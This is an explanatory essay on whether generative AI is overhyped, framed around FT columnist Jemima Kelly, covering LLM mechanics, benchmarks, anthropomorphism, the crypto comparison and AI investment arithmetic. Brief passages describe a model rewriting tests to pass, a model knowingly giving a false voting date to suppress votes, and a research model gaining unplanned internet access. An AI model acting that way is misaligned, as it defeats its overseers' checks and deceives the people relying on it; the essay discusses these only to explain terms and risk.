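# Jemima Kelly's scepticism about generative AI after ChatGPT

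## Jemima Kelly and the columns on generative AI

Jemima Kelly is a columnist at the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, and criticised cryptocurrency before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. ChatGPT set off a boom in generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound, video or code after training on large collections of examples. People also began to argue about how much of the excitement is hype, meaning promotion or coverage that claims more than the evidence at the time supports.

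Before making that argument, Kelly worked on the markets desk at the news agency Reuters from 2013 to 2018, writing mainly about foreign exchange and bitcoin. She then joined the FT, where she first became known for her work at Alphaville, the paper's markets and finance blog, according to HowTheLightGetsIn's festival biography, *Jemima Kelly*. The biography describes her column as covering society, politics and ideas, "ranging from culture wars to crypto". Kelly also writes long features, travel pieces and a quarterly column called "Adventures in Woo Woo", and has written for The Economist. The biography does not mention AI.

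In 2022 Kelly hosted "A Sceptic's Guide to Crypto", a series within the FT's technology podcast, Tech Tonic. In a review on Chartable that September, one listener called Kelly "far more than a sceptic" and complained that the series was one-sided. The listener likened it to early predictions that online shopping would never take off because it was full of scams. Anyone sceptical of a new technology can expect to hear this comparison, but it is weaker than it looks, because plenty of technologies that drew early doubts later failed.

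A search for Kelly's columns on generative AI from November 2022 to December 2026 found no full text, headline, summary or quotation. Such columns may well exist, since the FT keeps most of its journalism behind a paywall and a weekly columnist on society and ideas would have had many occasions to write about AI. Without them, there is no dated record of what Kelly has argued about AI, what merits she has conceded it has, or whether her view changed as the models improved. Her crypto journalism doesn't show what she thinks of AI, since a person can think bitcoin worthless and still find chatbots useful.

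### ChatGPT and how it produces an answer

A chatbot is a program that people use through conversation. OpenAI, then a start-up, released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* recounts that a million people tried it within five days. It appealed to people because it would attempt almost any piece of writing. In *Will the latest chatbot replace this column?*, Linehan (2022) listed some early requests, including a magazine article on internet trolls, a dialogue about whether God exists, and a description of a solar eclipse in Egypt in iambic pentameter. Linehan, a columnist at The Irish Times, asked ChatGPT for an article on whether it could replace him, and it produced one that began with the statement that this was unlikely.

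ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and during training the vectors of related words move closer together, as Jones (2026) explained in a Gresham College lecture. The model uses the vectors of all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", for example, it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and share the remaining 0.1 among thousands of alternatives. In training, a program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more probable. It repeats this over a huge amount of text.

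That alone gives a system that continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of several answers is best. When a user types a question, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end.

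A language model does not look up facts as it generates text. It can produce a false sentence because the wording is probable, and a false statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. Developers have since connected chatbots to web search and other tools so that the chatbots can check some claims against outside sources, but the model still writes its answer token by token.

### Four meanings of "overhyped"

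People who call generative AI overhyped can mean quite different things by it, and the evidence that would prove them right differs too.

They may mean that the systems do little. Tests can settle much of this claim about ability, by showing whether the answers are correct, whether the code runs and whether people get more work done. It is also the claim most likely to go out of date, because a fair description of a 2022 model may be wrong about later ones.

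The objection may instead be to how people describe the systems, and above all to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as beliefs, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Better test results alone do not answer this objection, because a program could write excellent verse about an eclipse without experiencing anything.

A financial journalist's scepticism might be about asset prices. The investment case for a company is the argument that money put into it will earn an adequate return, and a bubble is a rise in asset prices or investment beyond what later earnings can justify. Judging either requires figures for revenue and costs, and estimates of how long the equipment will last and how much competitors will push prices down. How impressive the product is matters only to the extent that it affects these factors.

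Finally, the complaint may be that the makers promise too much. A reader can test this by comparing what an executive said would happen, and by when, with what did happen. A company can miss its own forecast badly and still have built something valuable.

Kelly might hold any of these views about generative AI, or none of them. It matters which, because an argument against one often doesn't refute the others. For example, the podcast listener's point about online shopping is a reply to people who wrongly thought the web would be of little use. But many investors who bought shares in internet retailers in 1999 still lost most of their money.

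## What chatbots can do and whether to describe them in human terms

Sceptics have argued that chatbots are less able than they seem and that people shouldn't describe them in human terms. Nothing on record shows whether Kelly agrees. The closest remark, which HowTheLightGetsIn displays under Kelly's name, is "The hunger for 'content' is keeping us culturally stuck", but this could as easily be about streaming or social media as AI.

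### Fluent answers and real ability

People judge strangers partly by how well they speak. *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence* argues that this habit leads them to underrate disabled people who have difficulty speaking, and to overrate ChatGPT because they assume that a program which writes good sentences must understand them. The essay argues that the error is specific to language, and contrasts chatbots with image generators such as Midjourney. It disagrees with some critics who attribute the error to a general human tendency to find faces and voices in random patterns.

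A footnote in a person's essay is some evidence that the writer looked something up. Prospect's *When AI thinks you're dead* explains that a language model adds footnotes because the academic writing it imitates has them. Librarians have met dismayed students who were looking for papers that ChatGPT had invented. The article also reports that ChatGPT kept making the same errors when asked repeatedly for a biography of the article's writer. Polished writing used to take some care, but a chatbot produces it whether or not the content is right, so a reader who relies on polish will trust the false answers as much as the true ones.

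Many people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks, in December 2022, thought there was little ability behind its fluency. In *ChatGPT*, which ran in The Spectator under the line "just a clever toy", Leith passed on programmers' reports that its code was passable but didn't strictly work. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* collected press coverage from that month, including an Atlantic article that also advised treating it as a toy and a report that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong. These descriptions of the model were fair at the time but poorly predicted how people would use it. By the following August, Fortune (2023) was reporting uses as serious as psychotherapy and legal briefs, while Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, doubted that any model of the day was free of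 hallucination.

It would be unfair to call the models of late 2026 toys. Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many academic disciplines, and its questions have short, checkable answers, so models get no credit for writing well. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The tools may explain some of the gain, but it is still very large for a period of under two years.

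Mathematical results are even harder to dismiss as mere fluency. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so persuasive wording can't make up for a step that doesn't follow.

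Language models produce text by prediction, but this doesn't settle what they can do, because predicting the next line of a correct proof may require a great deal of mathematics. That is a problem for the popular sceptical argument that AI is a "digital parrot" guessing the next word from patterns in its training data, as an essay that Bangor University republished from The Conversation puts it. The writer seems to partly accept this, and describes AI as the most powerful tool they have ever had.

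The sceptics' claims about reliability are better supported. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, reports that even the best tools produce some false information however people use them, and that the rate depends heavily on the topic. In one study it cites, ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, a far lower share than earlier studies had found. The tools are less reliable outside such well-covered topics. The article's examples include a chatbot that misled an Air Canada customer and OpenAI's transcription system Whisper, which made up passages in records of medical conversations.

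Voting rules vary by place and change often. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

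These questions require only a current fact, not deep reasoning, but the company whose model scored 74.2% on the exam had the worst result of those three. A person who could do the exam could almost certainly look up a registration deadline. That inference doesn't hold for chatbots, so a user can't safely assume that a chatbot that gives one brilliant answer will give a reliable one later.

Chatbots show a different kind of weakness on longer pieces of work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had the results graded by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index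 of benchmarks. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This was one organisation's work, judged by its own standard, and other employers might have lower standards. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Even so, the result gives the argument about fluency stronger support than it has had since 2022. A report that misses the main finding can read as well as one that includes it, and only someone who knows the subject will notice the omission. If the models also overrate their own work, asking them to check it won't fully solve the problem.

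Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, warned that people who call AI useless lose all credibility with anyone whose own experience shows otherwise, and that they damage other criticism of AI too. His advice was good in 2023 and is even better now. A sceptic can still say that fluency is no evidence that a particular answer is right, but can no longer reasonably say that the systems have little beyond fluency.

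### Words borrowed from people

None of these results shows that a chatbot thinks or feels in the way a person does. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, want people to stop using words such as "learning", "thinking" and "deciding" for generative AI. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, they argue that the words are inaccurate, make the technology's harms worse and help large technology companies control the debate about regulation. The journalist Zach Seward, quoted by Willison (2024), traced the problem to the field's own vocabulary, including "neural", "attention" and "hallucination", and called AI the most anthropomorphised technology in history.

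"Hallucination" is a more misleading term than "attention" or "learning". Engineers use "attention" for a calculation that sets how much weight each earlier piece of text gets, and "learning" for adjusting a model's internal numbers. These words do little harm among people who know this. But hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model generating text perceives nothing. The model also generates true and false sentences by the same process of prediction, as Amodei pointed out to Fortune, so it is misleading to suggest that a false sentence is a breakdown in its usual checking of facts.

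"Understands" has two meanings, and people often argue without noticing that they are using different ones. A teacher who says that a student understands fractions usually means that the student can use them on new problems. In this sense, a model that proves an open conjecture understands some mathematics. But the word can also refer to the experience of grasping something, and a test score can't show whether a model has that. The essay from Bangor University argues that a model can't have this experience because AI has no body, senses, hunger or pain. This assumes that consciousness needs a body, which some scientists believe but nobody has established. The economist Yanis Varoufakis takes a more careful position in *AI and the False Consciousness Trap* (2026). He accepts that it may be becoming impossible to determine that chatbots aren't conscious, but insists that this is no reason to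 conclude that they are.

### Why people trust a program that says "I"

The words used to describe chatbots matter more because chatbots act like people. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, separates the human-like features that developers choose from those that training produces. Developers choose the name, the voice, the chat window and the icon that makes the program look as if it is typing. The other features come from training, because people wrote most of the text that models learn from, and people write about their experiences and feelings.

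Psychologists have a fairly simple explanation for why these cues work. People know far more about humans than about anything else, so when something behaves a little like a person, they use that knowledge to fill in what they don't know about it. They mostly do this without noticing, and knowing better doesn't prevent it. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments from 1994 in which Nass, Steuer and Tauber found that participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) describes a similar experience, in which its two writers first tried ChatGPT and found themselves typing "please", a word they had never used to a computer.

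Chérif and Lemoine (2019), cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that users had more emotional trust in a digital assistant with a realistic voice than in one with a synthetic voice, and a stronger sense that someone was there. Moussawi and Benbunan-Fich (2021) found that assistants which spoke fluently seemed more intelligent and competent. People are more likely to give extra tasks to an assistant that seems competent. This suggests that a chatbot's design can affect how capable people think it is without changing what it can do. Both studies predate ChatGPT and deal with speech, so they are indirect evidence about a program that types "I". Human likeness can also backfire in healthcare, where human-like robots can make patients feel ashamed and reluctant to share important information.

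Companies know that a human manner helps sell AI products. Underwood (2024) argues in *Should artificial intelligence be person-shaped?* that the whole point of OpenAI's 2024 demonstration of GPT-4o was to show off an expressive, human-sounding and noticeably gendered voice. Underwood used to insist on the term "machine learning" to keep the focus on modelling data, but found that harder once a company was openly marketing a machine that sounded like a person.

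The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to chatbots saying "I" because it hides who is responsible. In a New York Times example quoted by FlowingData, ChatGPT turned down a request in 2023 with a first-person apology, and Shneiderman proposed that it should instead say that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. The apology makes the refusal sound like the chatbot's decision, while Shneiderman's version tells the user which company made the rule, and so where to complain. The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* also calls for chatbots to stop saying "I", and raises the possibility that companies use it because it is seductive. Users can also act themselves, and the Bangor University essay describes telling chatbots to speak in the third person, avoid emotional terms and, in voice chats, sound a bit like a robot.

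Many young people use chatbots for company as well as for information. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, in 16 countries, found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The chatbots may not have caused this, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to them. Earlier research that Akbulut and colleagues review found this pattern with virtual companions. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person. People can also enjoy talking to a chatbot without believing that it has feelings, much as they talk to a pet without expecting it to follow the conversation.

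### The case for human words

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, uses human terms for AI on purpose. In *On the necessity of a sin*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he describes dropping the quotation marks around "thinks" partway through a book about AI, though he grants that the experts who object have good reasons. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's explanation that the words are metaphors and that current systems have no consciousness or emotions. But Mollick says people find AI easiest to work with if they think of it as "an alien person rather than a human-built machine".

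A stronger defence of human terms than their convenience for users is that words such as "goal" and "belief" can help people predict what a system will do. Someone playing against a chess program can't work out its next move from its code, but can predict it quite well by assuming that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, without supposing that it enjoys winning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. You treat the system as if it had beliefs and goals, work out what it would do if it had them, and keep the description as long as the predictions come true.

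The same method works for language models. Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. If the model's goal is a working program, it will fix the fault. If its goal is only to pass, it may rewrite the tests. The engineer can find out which description is better by leaving the tests editable and seeing whether the model changes them. The model picks probable tokens in both cases, so describing it that way doesn't help predict which one will occur.

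This defence has limits, because human terms can lead readers to expect too much of a chatbot. A person who believes that a deadline is Monday will say so however you word the question. If a chatbot answers "Monday" to one wording and "Friday" to another, it is a mistake to say that it believes either, because "believes" implies consistent answers. Readers may also take a metaphor literally. Varoufakis makes this complaint about Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene", and argues that ascribing selfishness or consciousness to genes and chatbots distorts the science and makes possible "new forms of tyranny". That danger seems remote in one of his examples, giraffes' necks, but it is easier to see how a company might benefit if the public blamed its chatbot instead of its managers.

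### "The model lied"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when voter registration closes, and it gives a date a week too late without hedging. We could say in human terms that the chatbot lied, or in mechanical terms that the model generated the date because that wording was probable given the question and its training, and the program didn't check it against a current source.

Saying that a chatbot lies is a good warning. Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, argues that misleading users is the most direct harm language models do, and that new users will immediately understand "ChatGPT will lie to you". They are less likely to sit through an explanation of why lying implies intent and why "hallucinate" isn't quite right either. Willison also thinks people should resist anthropomorphism, but he puts the warning first. The philosopher A. C. Grayling uses the word "lie"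 without suggesting that a chatbot is a person. He writes in *Ultimate Things* that a bot can lie, mislead and even cause death, though it can't be deceived or harmed itself.

But a liar knows the truth, or thinks so, and wants someone to believe something else. Nothing in the example shows that the model had the right date and hid it. A user who takes the word literally may ask the chatbot to be honest, which won't help if it has no current information. The mechanical description suggests a remedy, making the program check an official source. But it is long and dull, and it gives the user little help in deciding when to be suspicious, since true answers are also probable wordings.

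It is usually better to say that the chatbot gave the wrong date and that the company let it answer without checking. This is nearly as short as "the model lied", and it makes clear who could have prevented the mistake. Suppose instead that the model had found the right date on an official website, recorded it in its working notes, and then given the user a different one because its instructions rewarded it for keeping people from voting. "Lied" would then be the better word, whether or not the model felt anything, because saying only that it generated a false date would leave out the most important fact.

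## The crypto comparison, the investment case and executives' promises

No available column, interview or quotation shows Kelly comparing the AI boom with the one in cryptocurrency, though the comparison would be natural given Kelly's 2022 podcast on crypto. None shows Kelly disputing an AI executive's promise either. Other critics of crypto have compared the two booms at length, and some parts of the comparison hold up much better than others.

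### Promoters and the fear of missing out

Castor and Gerard (2023), who write about cryptocurrency, called AI "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters". They gave some good examples. The venture capital firm Sequoia had published a glowing profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. It deleted the profile, and by June 2023 its home page was all about AI. Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, had broadened its focus to include AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was also behind Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes.

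Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also made the comparison, telling the FT that AI had attracted hype and "maybe some grifting", as crypto had. Fortune (2024) reported his worry that this would harm the science. In an FT column, *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) described bitcoin miners turning to AI computing. He also reported that some fund managers thought miners that had borrowed to expand might be vulnerable if demand fell.

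This overlap is real, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is valuable. Venture capitalists look for anything that might grow quickly, so they invest in both good and bad technologies. Sequoia backed FTX, but it was also an early investor in Google. The overlap is a good reason to ignore these investors' enthusiasm, but not to believe the opposite of what they say.

The fear of missing out also drove both booms. One market commentator told Fortune in July 2023 that it was pushing more and more shares to "ridiculous heights". Buying a token out of this fear does little except raise its price, but in AI the fear also leads managers to buy the product. The economist Daron Acemoglu told the FT that managers were under a lot of pressure "to do something with AI" and that few were doing anything very creative with it, according to MIT News. Their spending is real revenue for AI companies, but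 it may stop if the projects disappoint. The fear can therefore inflate an AI company's sales as well as its share price, which makes sales a less reliable sign of value.

### Promises ahead of uses

Molly White, a researcher and critic of cryptocurrency, was wary of assuming that the AI boom must be like the crypto boom. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, White described trying the tools before judging them. ChatGPT wrote a short program to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, which worked after White changed the file location. Anthropic's Claude found several mistakes in a newsletter but also reported some that weren't there. When White was building a browser extension, the coding assistant Copilot kept suggesting plausible code that didn't work, so White turned it off.

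White doesn't think blockchains are useless either. A blockchain is a shared record that no single party controls. It lets people who don't trust one another coordinate, and it is hard to censor, but it is slow and expensive. Many projects that adopted one didn't need those strengths, so they got only the weaknesses. White concluded in April 2024 that AI was more broadly useful than blockchains, but that both did a poor job of much of what people tried to do with them, and neither could do what its makers said it might one day do. OODA Loop's *Will A.I. Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (2024) excerpted an opinion article that quoted this comparison and argued that admitting AI's flaws would help people invest more efficiently.

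White underestimated what AI could become. Language models' proofs of open conjectures in 2026 are strong evidence that they can produce novel ideas, which White thought they couldn't do. Better models do less to resolve White's doubts about whether some uses are worth having. If one person uses AI to write an email and another uses AI to read it, a more capable model doesn't make the email more necessary.

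Even some harsh critics and crypto enthusiasts grant that AI does more than blockchains. Castor and Gerard concede that AI "is interesting and does things". A reader replied that they found deep learning useful in their own research, while blockchain had come up only when someone at a meeting asked whether it would make the group look innovative. CoinDesk's newsletter piece *Crypto and AI Save Us From the Hype* (2023) predicted that AI would have a considerable impact but argued that the hype was setting the field up for disappointment.

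White also says that AI has "similarly monstrous costs" to blockchains. These include electricity and water, low pay for the workers who sort training data, the use of people's work without consent, and lost jobs. But White notes that AI companies don't waste computing on purpose the way bitcoin miners do. The bitcoin network makes its puzzles harder as more machines join. Doubling the machines therefore roughly doubles the electricity use without producing more bitcoin, whereas twice as much AI equipment can answer about twice as many questions.

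AI companies could make money even if the answers don't justify the costs, because a company's profits leave out costs that fall on other people, such as a writer who loses work to a chatbot. White's objection could therefore remain a good one even if investors do very well out of AI.

### Where an investor's return comes from

The crypto and AI booms have been promoted in similar ways, but the biggest difference between them is how investors can make money. Bitcoin and many other tokens pay no interest or dividend, so someone who buys one for $100 and wants to make 20% needs another person to pay $120 for it. To profit, that person will need a later buyer to pay still more. An AI company sells subscriptions and computing, and if it makes enough profit, it can pay its owners even if nobody wants to buy their shares.

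But a company with real revenue can still be a bad investment if its price is too high. CFG's *AI Hype the FAQ* put OpenAI's valuation at about 46 times its annual revenue, though those figures are now old. If investors eventually value such a company at five times its revenue, its revenue must grow about ninefold just to keep the valuation where it is. For investors to earn 10% a year over ten years, with no dividends or new shares, revenue must grow about 24-fold. Even tenfold growth, a great success by most standards, would disappoint them.

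Thornhill found similar optimism in October 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $500bn although it was on course to burn through $8.5bn that year. The data company Palantir traded at 225 times its expected annual profit. Thornhill accepted that the boom might produce useful things but thought a speculative bubble was also forming. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, likewise expected AI to transform the economy but also expected that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money".

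Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, defended the boom in the same column. He said that a company that built artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and then something far more capable, would probably be worth more than any company in history. Even a small chance of owning that company could be worth a lot. But if several companies got there at about the same time, competition would push down their prices, and most of the benefit would go to customers. Schmidt also said that the people investing their money "are not stupid". This is weak evidence, because intelligent investors can make bad bets, as Sequoia's partners did when they backed FTX.

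### What $500bn of equipment has to earn

A simple calculation shows how much revenue the spending on AI requires. It is an illustration, and isn't Kelly's. Suppose companies spend $500bn on equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless, and their investors require a return of 10% a year. Earning $100bn a year would only give the investors their money back. To pay the return as well, the equipment has to earn the same amount each year, after running costs, of

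$500bn × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $132bn.

In the first year, $50bn of this is the 10% return and the other $82bn repays part of the investment. That leaves $418bn outstanding, so the second year's return is about $42bn and more of the payment repays the investment. The fifth payment clears the balance.

The companies must also cover running costs, such as electricity and staff. If running costs take half of revenue, the companies need about $264bn in revenue a year, and if running costs take 70%, they need about $440bn. The lower figure would require 1.1 billion subscribers at $20 a month, though many businesses pay far more. Taxes would raise these figures.

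The result also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Thornhill cites the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, who estimate that chips for the most advanced AI work have a useful life of about three years. If all $500bn went on such chips, they would have to earn $201bn a year after running costs. But Azhar and Warren also estimate that only about a third of AI investment goes on short-lived assets. If the other two-thirds went on buildings and power supplies that lasted 15 years, the investment would have to earn an average of about $111bn a year over the first three years, less than in the original example. Short-lived chips are therefore a smaller problem for the investment case than they may seem, as long as companies can keep using the buildings.

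Continued spending matters more. If companies every year bought $500bn of equipment that lasts five years, after five years all the equipment in use would have to earn about $660bn a year. At the same running costs, that would require about $1.3 trillion in annual revenue.

Actual spending is on roughly this scale. By April 2026, the largest cloud companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into chips and data centres. The podcaster Derek Thompson had been convinced that AI was becoming one of the biggest bubbles in the history of capitalism, but by then, in the episode *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, he was less sure, despite its title. OpenAI and Anthropic had added billions of dollars in a few weeks, and the rise of AI agents was starting to change his mind.

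Billions in revenue is still far less than hundreds of billions in spending. Those two companies don't earn all the revenue from AI, since cloud companies also rent computing to other customers and use AI to sell advertising. But adding up every company's sales would count some money twice, because OpenAI's computing costs are its supplier's revenue.

Fast growth could close the gap, but it would have to come soon. Revenue of $30bn that doubled every year would pass $264bn in a little over three years. By then, the first chips would be near or past the end of their useful life.

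### Adoption and profit

Growth like that will last only if customers find the products worth paying for. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

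McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The models improved a great deal over the same period, so better models alone don't seem to be enough to raise that share. Companies may need time to reorganise their work, or competition may be forcing them to pass the savings on to customers. In the second case, AI would be creating value that doesn't appear in the profits of the companies using it, and they might keep paying for it because their rivals do.

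These surveys cover different groups of companies and people, so dividing one figure by another would be misleading. They also measure only the customers' side of the business, and customers could profit from a chatbot that loses its maker money, or gain nothing from one that makes its maker money.

Investors once valued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, at more than $1bn. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism (October 2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32m, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement.

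That is about 3% of $1bn. But CFG lists Character.AI among the start-ups that larger companies, in this case Google, acquired mainly for their talent, so that deal had already taken much of the value before the auction. Few other AI companies have faced such lawsuits. The bankruptcy proves that a popular AI product can fail as a business, but it is weak evidence about whether most will.

### How companies and the press raised expectations

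Investors and customers came to expect a lot from generative AI. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how companies and journalists presented chatbots between November 2022 and August 2024. It covers the websites of six popular chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures (including Bankman-Fried) and 86 articles from The New York Times.

The study's title comes from an early ChatGPT page that invited users to "Ask me anything". The invitation made the chatbot seem like a source of knowledge, although it couldn't yet look anything up. Bareis calls this "strategic ignorance". Journalists then added to the excitement with stories about strange behaviour, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a New York Times reporter to leave his wife.

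Newspapers also presented the competition between companies as a battle. Bareis found that The New York Times used this metaphor more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told the paper that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". The comparison between the newspaper and the executives is the study's most useful finding, because it suggests that journalists add to the hype as well as repeating what executives say.

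Bareis is less convincing on whether the expectations were wrong. The study defines hype as "exaggerated and implausible", so calling a forecast hype assumes that the forecast is implausible and can't be evidence that it is. Bareis also says that the people behind hype don't care whether their claims are true. The wording of a website or blog post can't show that, and some of the 17 may have believed what they said.

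The same problem affects the claim that warnings about AI are a form of promotion. Bareis argues that talk of an apocalypse drew maximum attention to chatbots and away from present harms. Castor and Gerard had similarly argued that Altman's product sounds more impressive if it could destroy humanity. Bareis notes that no company paused development after an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month halt. OpenAI has since paused development for shorter periods. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it reported that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Stopping work is expensive, so it is harder to dismiss as marketing than an open letter.

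### Promises with a deadline

Many of the boldest statements about AI can't be proved wrong, because they have no deadline. Altman has said that the benefits could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine", which no result could contradict. Even "soon" sets no definite date. In 1958 the US Navy said that the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, would soon "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence", as Fortune recalled in its July 2023 article. Machines now talk, see and write, but anyone who invested in 1958 would have waited decades for them to do so.

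An advert for a product on sale should show what the product can already do. In Microsoft's Super Bowl commercial of February 2024, someone asked Copilot to "Write code for my 3D open world game". White gave the same request to GitHub Copilot, the version made for programmers. It returned an apology, an explanation that this was a complex task, and a short script for moving an object around.

A forecast by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has proved more accurate. Bareis uses her as an example of politicians repeating the industry's expectations. In May 2025 she said the Commission had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected this "already next year". Scientists and campaign groups criticised her for hyping AI. By the end of 2026, models had proved long-open conjectures but still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees.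 "Approach" is vague enough to fit both results, but 2026 now looks much closer to the truth than 2050.

OpenAI set itself a clearer deadline in October 2025, when Altman announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and admitted that the company might fail. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met the goal.

The company's later figures give some idea of what this intern can do. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

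OpenAI kept this promise on a fair reading of the word "intern". People expect an intern to need help with many tasks, and White had used the same comparison in 2024 for tools that could do far less. Anyone expecting a new employee who could handle most short assignments alone would be disappointed, because the agents still failed more than half of them. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but its customers would need a great deal of useful work from such agents to justify that bill.

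OpenAI's next deadline is March 2028, for an automated AI researcher. "Researcher" is as open to interpretation as "intern", and the case for investing in AI depends on it far more. OpenAI could make this promise easier to check by saying now which tasks the system must complete, how often it must succeed, and how much help it may have.
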